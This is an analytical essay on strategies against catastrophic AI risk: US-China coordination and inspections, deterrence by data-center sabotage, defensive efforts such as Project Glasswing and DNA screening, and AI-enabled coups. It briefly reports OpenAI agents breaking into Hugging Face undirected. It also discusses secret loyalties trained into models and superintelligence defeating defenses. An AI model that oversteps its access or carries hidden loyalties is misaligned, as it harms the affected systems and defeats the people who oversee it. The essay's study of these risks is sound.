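Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still fail to reach a deal, because they would disagree about how much power each should end up with. Washington would probably reject Plan A because it lets Chinese companies catch up. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

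Whether this rules out a deal depends partly on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. Suppose winning safely is worth 100 to a country, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. An equal deal is worth 50 to each side. If the United States gives itself a 70 percent chance of winning and sees no risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 70, so it refuses the deal. It should accept once it puts the risk of the race ending in catastrophe above about 29 percent.

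A deal worth 65 to the United States and 35 to China makes sense at a lower level of perceived risk. The United States should accept it if it puts the risk above about 7 percent. China should accept it at any level of risk if it agrees that its chance of winning is only 30 percent. But if China thinks the race is even, it should accept only if it puts the risk above 30 percent. So two governments that are both worried about the risk can still fail to agree if each is too confident of winning.

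The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether inspection or disarmament should come first. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would control dangerous atomic facilities and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons before arranging inspections. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

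Restraint should be more attractive with AI than with nuclear weapons, because superintelligence poses dangers to its own builder that make winning the race less valuable. These dangers, which range from loss of control to dictatorship at home, have no close equivalent in nuclear weapons.

But AI is far more useful than most weapons that countries have renounced. When the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, it already had nuclear weapons and saw little military need for biological ones. Limits on AI would affect hospitals, banks and armies. Plan A reduces the disruption by letting companies keep improving and selling AI under a common limit.

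Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the plan's proponents expect China to find an enforced tie attractive because China is behind in AI. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control. Plan A would expose sensitive research, constrain the military and weaken the Communist Party's authority, and a tie with the United States wouldn't address those concerns.

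In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduce, Kokotajlo prefers the precedent of the Second World War. American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly during the war, although their countries had been near-enemies before it and Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project. Deep distrust therefore doesn't rule out close cooperation. But both governments were already convinced that Nazi Germany was dangerous, and governments today are much less sure that AI is.

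### What inspections can settle

Plan A relies on inspectors who track chips and monitor data centers. Friedman points out that the project's own assessment lists core parts of this system as not started or behind schedule. Countries would also have to trust each other's initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and whoever settles disputes, and they would need some assurance that inspectors weren't spying.

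Inspections don't have to catch every violation to deter cheating. The AI Futures Project thinks a secret Chinese project would have too little chance of winning to be worth trying. One reader objects that China could gain by signing and cheating even if the secret project failed, because the deal would still slow the United States. However, the deal would also slow the Chinese companies that complied with it, and China would risk losing the deal if anyone found the project.

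Tom Davidson of Forethought identifies a more serious problem. By the later years of Plan A, so many chips would exist that a secret project might reach superintelligence within a week. A government that merely suspected such a project would be tempted to start its own first, so even a small chance of missing a violation could cause the agreement to collapse.

Past agreements have also collapsed over problems that inspectors couldn't fix. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. START, signed in 1991, and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons for decades, with inspectors visiting each other's bases. New START broke down over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026. These cases support Friedman's view that monitoring can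 show whether a country is breaking the rules but can't give it a reason to keep accepting them.

The 1972 ban on biological weapons has lasted much longer without any inspection system, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly employing tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Russia admitted to the program only in 1992. The ban is still in force despite these violations, and no country openly claims to have such weapons.

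That kind of partial success would be less useful for AI. The world survived the Soviet program because the Soviet Union never used the weapons in a major war, but an AI project that loses control of its system could cause a catastrophe without anyone deciding to attack. AI is also easier to copy than a missile. Inspectors can limit training by counting chips, but once a dangerous model leaks, others can run it with far fewer chips than training it required.

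### Whether there is enough time

Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. American and Russian negotiators took about a year to write New START, and the first strategic arms talks, in 1969–72, took two and a half years. A treaty text could therefore be ready in time if governments started soon, but they would also need the means to enforce it.

Friedman thinks Plan A badly underestimates how hard this part is. The plan goes from early prototypes to a nearly complete account of the world's AI chips in about three years. An American president couldn't order all of this, because private companies own the data centers, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and the Senate has to approve treaties. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have important parts of the chip supply chain and would bargain for their own terms.

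Governments have sometimes moved faster by accepting weaker agreements. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks, after years of failed talks. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how to inspect them. A US president can also save time by making an agreement without Senate approval, as Barack Obama did with the Iran nuclear deal, but a successor can then withdraw from it just as easily.

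Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. This plan could start without a foreign government's agreement, but it would still need domestic support. Friedman would begin with narrow, reversible steps such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections of civilian data centers, shared tests for catastrophic capabilities, and some relief from export controls in return. Governments could start on these quickly, but none of them would stop an intelligence explosion in 2028, so his approach works much better if timelines are long.

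### What governments did in 2026

The diplomacy of late 2026 looks more like Friedman's first steps than like Plan A. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would first meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration prefers the word "superintelligence" for AI in general.

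US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims on November 10, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also expected them to keep competing, and said the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue.

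Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, and that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is also harder to check, because "involved" could mean anything from making the decision to pressing a button when a computer recommends it.

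None of these steps limits how capable AI may become, and Trump rejects such limits. In Shenzhen he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to "control or stifle" the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). At home he has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29 he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

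The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes continuing disputes over American restrictions on advanced chips. George Chen, an analyst quoted in the article, suggests that the American and Chinese governments may prefer to build trust by starting with easier subjects, such as farm trade. Both governments expected their leaders to meet again in Miami in December.

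This record is strong evidence against an early slowdown. Trump's term runs until January 2029, just after Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research, so on that timeline a slowdown would need the agreement of a president who has promised not to give it. On longer timelines, the decision falls to a successor, who could build on whatever the talks have produced. The talks do refute the extreme skeptical claim that rivalry rules out any cooperation on AI.

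### Unlikely, or not worth working on

Even *AI 2040* says governments will probably not adopt Plan A. But the value of working on an agreement depends on how much the work improves its chances, and that improvement can be substantial even when the chances are low.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a crisis that makes governments willing to negotiate. Without preparation, they reach a deal in a quarter of such crises, so the overall chance of a deal is 5 percent. If treaty text and monitoring equipment are ready, they reach a deal in half of them, and the overall chance rises to 10 percent. If a deal cuts the risk of catastrophe from 50 percent to 20 percent, preparation lowers the total risk by 1.5 percentage points. Skeptics would then need to show that the same money could reduce the risk more elsewhere, for example by two points through alignment research.

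The result depends on what happens if the deal fails. If half of all deals collapse, roughly the rate Plan A predicts, and the risk returns to the original 50 percent, the benefit of preparation falls to 0.75 points. If a collapse instead leads to a faster race with an 80 percent risk, the benefit disappears.

Preparation has some value even if no deal follows. Kokotajlo's list of smaller measures includes tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting the share of computing power that companies use for research, perhaps to 20 percent. A government could adopt any of these on its own. IFP, an American think tank, also supports preparing the option to slow AI, partly because it thinks a public backlash could otherwise produce badly designed rules, such as broad bans on new data centers. But it is unsure how much automation will accelerate progress, and it warns against using the option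 lightly.

Coordination work also draws on different people than alignment research does. An engineer who designs tamper-resistant chips or a diplomat who knows China is seldom choosing between that job and alignment research. Donors' money and politicians' attention are easier to move between efforts, so the displacement argument applies mainly to them. For example, a campaign that uses all its influence to push for a treaty might miss a chance to pass a modest safety law.

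### What skeptics would do instead

One alternative is for democracies to win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to be militarily decisive. He wanted the United States and its allies to protect their research from Chinese spies and keep a healthy lead, and they could use some of that lead to work on safety. Once they were clearly going to win, they could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting their rules.

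Aschenbrenner's plan postpones coordination until the United States can dictate terms, so it needs a lead that China accepts as unbeatable. The gap of about seven months that Epoch AI measured in early 2026 may not be enough. A growing lead could also provoke the kind of attack that Katzke and Futerman warn about.

His essay fitted a view already common in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American policy came to focus on slowing China by restricting its access to chips, and how technology leaders, investors and research groups apparently shaped the Biden administration's thinking. The influence of this view is a reason to expect resistance to a deal, but it also suggests that the resistance comes partly from choices people could reverse.

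*Please don't win the AI race* argues that racing would be a blunder even if American superintelligence were certain to stay under control. It asks American readers to imagine that China's public models are about six months ahead, that Chinese companies are rumored to have far better secret models, and that Beijing refuses to discuss rules. Readers who would then want Washington to take drastic action should expect Chinese officials to consider doing the same if the positions were reversed.

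Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang build their strategy on that reaction. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that rivals will sabotage any country that seeks sole control of superintelligence, using anything from covert interference with training to missile strikes on data centers. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction and think it already describes the position of the leading powers. If the threat deters every government from trying, it produces restraint without a treaty or trust.

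IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks this argument into separate claims and reviews the objections to each. For the threat to work, a government must notice a dangerous project in time, be able to stop it, and convince its rival that it would risk war to do so. Noticing the project in time is harder if the decisive advance is a better algorithm running in an ordinary-looking data center. Even a successful attack may only delay the project if copies of the model exist elsewhere.

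The threat could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. Friedman raises this problem for Plan A's proposal to make new data centers easy to destroy. Nuclear deterrence is relatively stable because each side would keep enough weapons to retaliate after an attack, but a country that expects to lose its data centers has a reason to strike first or to react too quickly to a false alarm. Clear rules about which projects would provoke an attack could reduce the danger. But the two governments would have to communicate those rules and believe each other, which requires some of the coordination that deterrence is meant to replace.

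Plan B of *AI 2040* goes beyond threats. The president puts all American AI development into a single national project and launches cyberattacks on Chinese data centers and chip factories, which escalate to physical sabotage. By 2031 China is still on course for superintelligence within the year. The president has to choose between handing power to AI systems that people may not be able to trust and going to war. *AI 2040* rejects both options and favors looking for another plan. It rates even a well-executed Plan B below Plan A, and the sabotage would make China much less willing to accept a deal later.

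## The case for building society's defenses first

Alignment and coordination are meant to control how dangerous AI behaves and who builds it. Advocates of building defenses first expect that control to fail eventually, because capabilities that one company has today will reach criminals and careless users within a few years. They would start by protecting likely targets, such as hospital computers, power grids and the air in crowded rooms.

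Defenses also work regardless of who or what is attacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any criminal directing them. Fixing a security flaw stops both agents like these and human criminals from exploiting it, and a hospital can install the fix without waiting for the United States and China to reach an agreement.

### Why dangerous capabilities spread

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two things a policy can try to control in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The first is the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any moment. Training them takes enormous data centers, so governments can find the few organizations able to do it. The second is a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. Reaching that level may be extremely expensive the first time, but the cost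 then falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first inspectors would only have to watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear nonproliferation has been difficult even without this problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that it took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that it was somewhat enforceable only because bombs require enriched uranium.

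This is a good argument against trying to lock up a capability forever, but not against delay. Toner thinks the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists is an attempt to lock it up forever. But she is glad that companies keep new models private for a while, and she thinks chip controls could help verify an agreement between the United States and China. Her argument doesn't count against Plan A's slowdown, because that slowdown limits the frontier.

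### Favoring protective technologies

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development. People may be unable to stop a dangerous technology, but they can slow it down and speed up the technologies that protect against it, so that the protection arrives first. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 under the name differential technology development. They favor technologies that make a dangerous one safer, defend against it, or replace it with a less risky one.

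Vitalik Buterin's version is "d/acc", which he introduced in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He wanted faster progress on sturdy infrastructure, protection from disease, computer security and tools that help people judge what is true. His follow-up essay, "d/acc: one year later" (translated as *Vitalik's new article*, Buterin 2025), describes the goal as "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration". Requiring defenses to be decentralized and democratic rules out some effective ones. Constant surveillance of everyone might stop terrorists, for example, but it would give whoever ran it the power that Buterin wants to keep dispersed.

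In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) take as given how far an AI capability has spread and ask how society can reduce the resulting harm. They divide the responses into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying their effects. If criminals are using AI to attack hospitals, the police can help society avoid some attacks by making arrest more likely. A hospital can defend itself by fixing security flaws in its software. If an attack succeeds anyway, staff can remedy the harm by restoring patient records from a backup. The backup helps even against a method that nobody foresaw, so remedies are especially valuable when people can't predict what AI will make possible.

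Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to election manipulation and to people losing control to AI decision-makers. The scheme therefore covers more than crime, but a remedy is possible only if people can still apply it.

### The adaptation buffer

Many of these technologies can be used for both defense and attack. An AI that finds flaws in hospital software is useful to the hospital and to a blackmailer, so it matters a great deal who uses it first. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

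Suppose a company builds the first model that can find a certain kind of software flaw, and anyone can get an equally capable model four months later. Repairing all the affected software takes nine months. If defenders start as soon as the first model exists, they finish in month 9, and attackers have an advantage for five months. If defenders have to wait until everyone can use such a model, they finish in month 13, and attackers have an advantage for nine months. Early access removes four months of danger, and it can't remove more because defenders have the model to themselves for only four months.

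Early access reduces the average flaw's exposure by a larger proportion than these totals suggest. If defenders make repairs at a steady rate, attackers can exploit the average flaw for 4.5 months without early access and about 1.4 months with it. Repairing the worst flaws first would reduce the harm further. But an attacker may need only one open flaw, so a hospital whose repair comes last is still exposed for the full five months.

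To close the remaining gap, developers could keep the model private for another five months, or defenders could learn to finish in four months. Defenders could also start before the model exists if they had a reliable forecast. Toner therefore favors modest delays and better forecasting. In 2025, she thought the buffer for one biological capability had already begun, because it was clear that models would soon help novices make known pathogens.

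A short buffer could realistically be four months, the smallest gap Epoch AI found between American models and the mostly open Chinese ones. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would match the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos Preview model within 6 to 12 months and might release their models without safeguards.

### Repairing software before attackers arrive

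Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing in April to make use of that buffer. It gave Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to organizations that maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also promised $100 million in free use of the model. In June it extended the program to about 150 more organizations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak and has committed $1 billion in subsidized access for it.

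The partners quickly found more flaws than they could easily handle. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Repairs were slower for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A repair took two weeks on average, but some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

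The backlog then grew. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public record of open-source flaws. On November 2 the record listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked "fixed". In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

Those figures make the program look worse than it is. The record probably misses some repairs, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. Some findings also need no repair. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and rated another six as minor. The record also leaves out what partners found in their own software. They reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to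 more security teams*.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches released so far, or about 7 percent of the flaws that Anthropic and its partners had verified. That share is also uncertain, because the survey behind it drew on only 33 reports and, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes, organizations sorted their findings in different ways.

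Companies can move faster when they own the code. Anthropic's customers used a public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that users of its security tool had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed between March and June, and that software had judged another 500,000 to be fixed. These figures come from the companies themselves and cover flaws of every kind, so they don't show how much harder an attack has become.

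For open-source projects, OpenAI pays security researchers to check each finding, remove duplicates and prepare a repair before contacting the maintainers. Maintainers accepted dozens of the resulting patches in the first five days. This approach addresses the real shortage, which is maintainers' time, because a few people do most of the work on many projects. OpenAI cites research on widely used projects which found that, in 94 percent of them, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 percent of a year's new code.

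A patch protects nobody until users install it. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organizations fully repaired only about 54 percent of the known flaws it tracked in firewalls and similar devices, and took a median of 32 days to do so. With two weeks to write the patch, the total is about a month and a half, well within a four-month buffer. Most of the danger comes from flaws that nobody has checked yet and patches that users never install.

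The newest patch often doesn't fit the older software versions that companies still run, so IBM and Red Hat rewrite patches for those versions. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the two companies have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws this way, although they haven't named the affected software or said how serious the flaws were.

So far attackers have made little use of what Anthropic found. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 flaws. This is weak evidence that the defenses are working, because many of the flaws are still secret and the buffer of 6 to 12 months that Anthropic predicted in June would end between December 2026 and June 2027. Schneier (2026) denies in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, defenders can do this work without special access,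 but so can attackers, and the buffer may already be over.

Anthropic widened access again in October and now offers three levels. In its own test of Claude Opus 5.5, described in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), safeguards stopped 46 of 50 hacking tasks at the most restricted level and none at the next level. Safe use of the wider access therefore depends on carefully checking who gets it.

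### Protecting people from engineered diseases

Copying a software fix costs almost nothing, but protecting people from disease often requires new equipment in every building. Toner suggests screening orders for dangerous genetic material, monitoring for outbreaks, and stockpiling masks and other protective equipment, though she stresses that she is not an expert.

Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. To screen an order, a supplier compares it with the DNA of dangerous pathogens and checks who the customer is. Free screening software exists, so most of the cost is staff time spent on suspicious orders. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who screen voluntarily, say they account for about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity.

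That figure overstates the protection. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had shipped them. An attacker can also look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so this defense needs common rules in many countries. In the United States, President Biden made screening a condition for federally funded research, but President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the rules.

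Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere showed in 2025 how defenders can use a buffer in biology. They used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins and found that many of the new versions got past screening software. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a patch. The updated tools caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to remain harmful.

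Detection helps when screening fails. The US program that tests sewage for viruses has covered roughly 40 percent of the population at a cost of about $125 million a year. It mostly looks for known viruses, so detecting an engineered one might require sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample but costs more. If infections double every four days, noticing an outbreak when one person in 1,000 has been infected instead of one in 100 gives officials about 13 extra days. The extra time is useful only if officials can act on the warning, such as by handing out stockpiled masks.

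Cleaning indoor air doesn't require advance warning of an outbreak. A 2023 standard from ASHRAE, an American engineering society, calls for 40 cubic feet of clean air per minute for each person in a classroom, or 1,000 for a class of 25. Two homemade filters, each built from a household fan and other materials for about $100 in total, can supply roughly that much. Equipping a million classrooms would cost about $200 million, plus replacement filters, and occupants would have to tolerate some noise. The standard is binding only if a government or building owner adopts it. The health benefit is also uncertain. A 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes found at most a modest reduction in respiratory infections.

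### If AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also favor resilience, but they expect society to have much more time to build it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rebuild their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread at a similar pace. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies have to turn them into reliable products, and people and organizations have to change how they work.

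They would therefore avoid drastic measures based on uncertain predictions and prefer policies that help in many possible futures. They oppose keeping AI in a few hands, partly because society would then depend on a few companies whose safeguards might fail. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would put more of the protection in email filters and web browsers.

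Project Glasswing partly supports the account of slow diffusion. Finding software flaws became much faster within weeks, but repairing them still depended on overworked people. Slow diffusion makes society safer, however, only if it slows attackers at least as much as defenders. To repair its systems, a hospital needs a budget, a contractor and a time when it can safely turn off its machines, while a criminal needs only a laptop and can choose the least prepared hospital.

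### When attack stays cheaper

More capable AI could eventually favor defenders even when both sides have it. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that extra investment may help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds each one with the same probability. Attackers can use only the flaws they find and defenders miss. If that probability is 10 percent, attackers can expect nine usable flaws. At 50 percent they can expect 25, but at 99 percent only about one.

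This result assumes that defenders repair everything they find. If they repair only a tenth of what they find, attackers who find 99 percent of the flaws can use about 89 of every 100. The low repair rates in open-source software are therefore a more serious problem for the defense route than the power of the attackers' tools. Better models would make this worse until repairs caught up.

There is less reason to expect defenders to eventually win in biology, because an attacker can release one pathogen in one place while defenders have to protect everyone. Buterin accepts that attackers may keep the advantage in some fields, but doesn't think one such field has to be disastrous. That view is reasonable for fraud, which society can survive even at high levels, but much harder to accept for a field in which one successful attack could kill a large part of the population.

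A different objection is that a superintelligence could search for weak points in all these defenses at once, including ones nobody had thought to protect. Toner explicitly leaves AI takeover out of her argument. She writes that people have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none with machines more capable than themselves. She also worries that very fast progress could bring several new threats within a few years, before society had adapted to any of them. Defenders might keep up by using an equally capable AI, but they would first have to solve alignment.

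Buterin has a fallback in case defense is too slow. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025) describes two measures: making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and a "soft pause" that would cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need new approval every week from several international bodies to keep running. The approval would apply to every chip or to none, so no country could exempt its own.

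A training run that takes three months on all of a company's chips would take 30 months on a tenth of them, so the company couldn't finish it during the pause. Defenders who were five months behind would have time to catch up. But the pause wouldn't stop people from running a dangerous model that they had already downloaded and that worked on ordinary computers, so governments would have to begin the pause before the capability spread. They would also have to agree years earlier to build the controls into the chips, so Buterin's protection against a failure of defense would work only if coordination had already succeeded.

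## The claim that misuse and governance, not alignment, are the harder problem

People who consider misuse and governance the harder problem argue that AI could be catastrophic even if researchers solved alignment and every system reliably did what its operators wanted. A terrorist could still use one to design a disease, and a president could use an army of them to stay in office. Companies and governments could also come to rely on AI so heavily that ordinary people lost their influence without anyone planning it.

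The natural objection is that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for now, because an aligned superintelligence could solve the other problems, and a misaligned one would take over, so they would never come up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) accepts this reasoning for some problems, such as discovering drugs, but rejects it for dangers that arrive before AI can help with them and for safeguards that people can put in place only beforehand.

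So anyone making this claim has to show that a danger would remain after alignment and that people can't leave it for aligned AI to handle.

### Mass harm by a small group

Attacks meant to kill millions are rare, partly because the people who want to commit them seldom have the skill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei's warning that a rented AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Suppose that one adult in a million wants to start a pandemic and one in 10,000 has the skill. Among five billion adults, the expected number with both is 0.5 if the two are unrelated. If AI gives the skill to one adult in 100, the expected number rises to 50.

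Solving alignment would remove part of this danger, because a developer could then reliably make its model refuse such requests. But anyone who runs their own model decides what it refuses, and a dangerous biological model may not need a huge data center. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used AI to design complete viral genomes, 16 of which produced viruses that killed bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, a relatively small model trained on the right data can do this kind of work and could also design toxins.

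It is less clear how much AI helps a beginner in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, randomly divided into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone, without a teacher or written instructions, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus, which together stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The graders didn't know who had used AI.

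Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

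These results are good evidence against a very large effect, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. As Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out, so few participants succeeded that one or two lucky ones could have swung the result. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

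The models are also out of date. Participants mostly used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models are more accurate. Newer models may help much more if bad advice was a large part of the problem, but better advice would help little if the beginners failed only because they lacked hands-on skill. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

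AI looks more dangerous in written tests than in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners spent up to 13 hours on computer-based biology problems with help from several models. Their scores on one test rose about fourfold, and they beat experts on several others. But high scores can be a poor guide to practical help. METR (2026) reports that o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet o3 was one of the models used in the trial.

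Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attacker has to complete a long series of steps, most of them physical. If there are seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of completing them all is less than 1 percent. If AI makes one step certain, that chance only doubles, to about 1.6 percent, but if AI raises the chance at every step to 70 percent, it rises to about 8 percent. The trial gives some reason to doubt that gains multiply like this, since the estimated improvement in completing all three core tasks was only 1.3-fold. But robotic laboratories might also let an attacker avoid much of the manual work. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through one.

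AI developers have become more worried about misuse. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training make biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk.

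These are companies' assessments of their own products. The cyber judgment is probably better supported, because a hacking test can closely resemble a real attack. In biology, developers have to infer the danger from written tests and partial laboratory work. According to Transformer, there was no known AI-enabled biological attack as of February 2026.

The risk of misuse mainly supports the case for the defense route, because aligning one developer's model does not restrain the owner of another. It is also an early danger, since an attacker doesn't need superintelligence. Hindustan Times reports that Britain has created an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States has imposed new rules on orders of synthetic DNA, according to a November 2026 notice in Homeland Security Newswire.

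### Taking power without supporters

A coup normally needs many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse or warn others. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could replace these people. They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state or a company executive could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
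- Someone could secretly train a loyalty into systems that other people, including the armed forces, go on to use.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

AI would also make a coup plot easier to hide. If the plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 0.004 percent. If it needs only 20 people, the chance is about 82 percent.

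Solving alignment could increase the danger of a coup, depending on whom the AI obeys. Plotters can't safely hand weapons to an AI that might ignore them, so a method for making AI obedient would remove one of their main obstacles. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups and auditors to look for secret loyalties. Alignment research would help with both, because a secret loyalty is a kind of hidden goal. But someone still has to choose the AI's rules, and an executive who can quietly change them can also remove the rule against helping with coups.

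The danger therefore calls for checks on companies and governments. Developers could publish the rules their systems follow and let outsiders verify them, and several independent bodies could share control of military AI. The voluntary White House Accord is a modest step in this direction. These checks are closest to the coordination route because they need common rules, but they limit who controls AI rather than how fast it improves.

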